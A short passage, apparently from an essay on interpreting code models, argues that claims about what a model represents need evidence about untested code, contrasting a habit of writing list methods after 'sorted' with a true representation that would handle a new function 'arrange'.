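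How much evidence a claim needs depends on what it implies about untested code. The claim that a model tends to write list methods after `sorted` implies nothing about a newly written function, `arrange`, that also returns a list. But if the model represents that `x` is a list, it should also get `x = arrange(word)` right, at least when the definition of `arrange` is in view and simple enough to follow.
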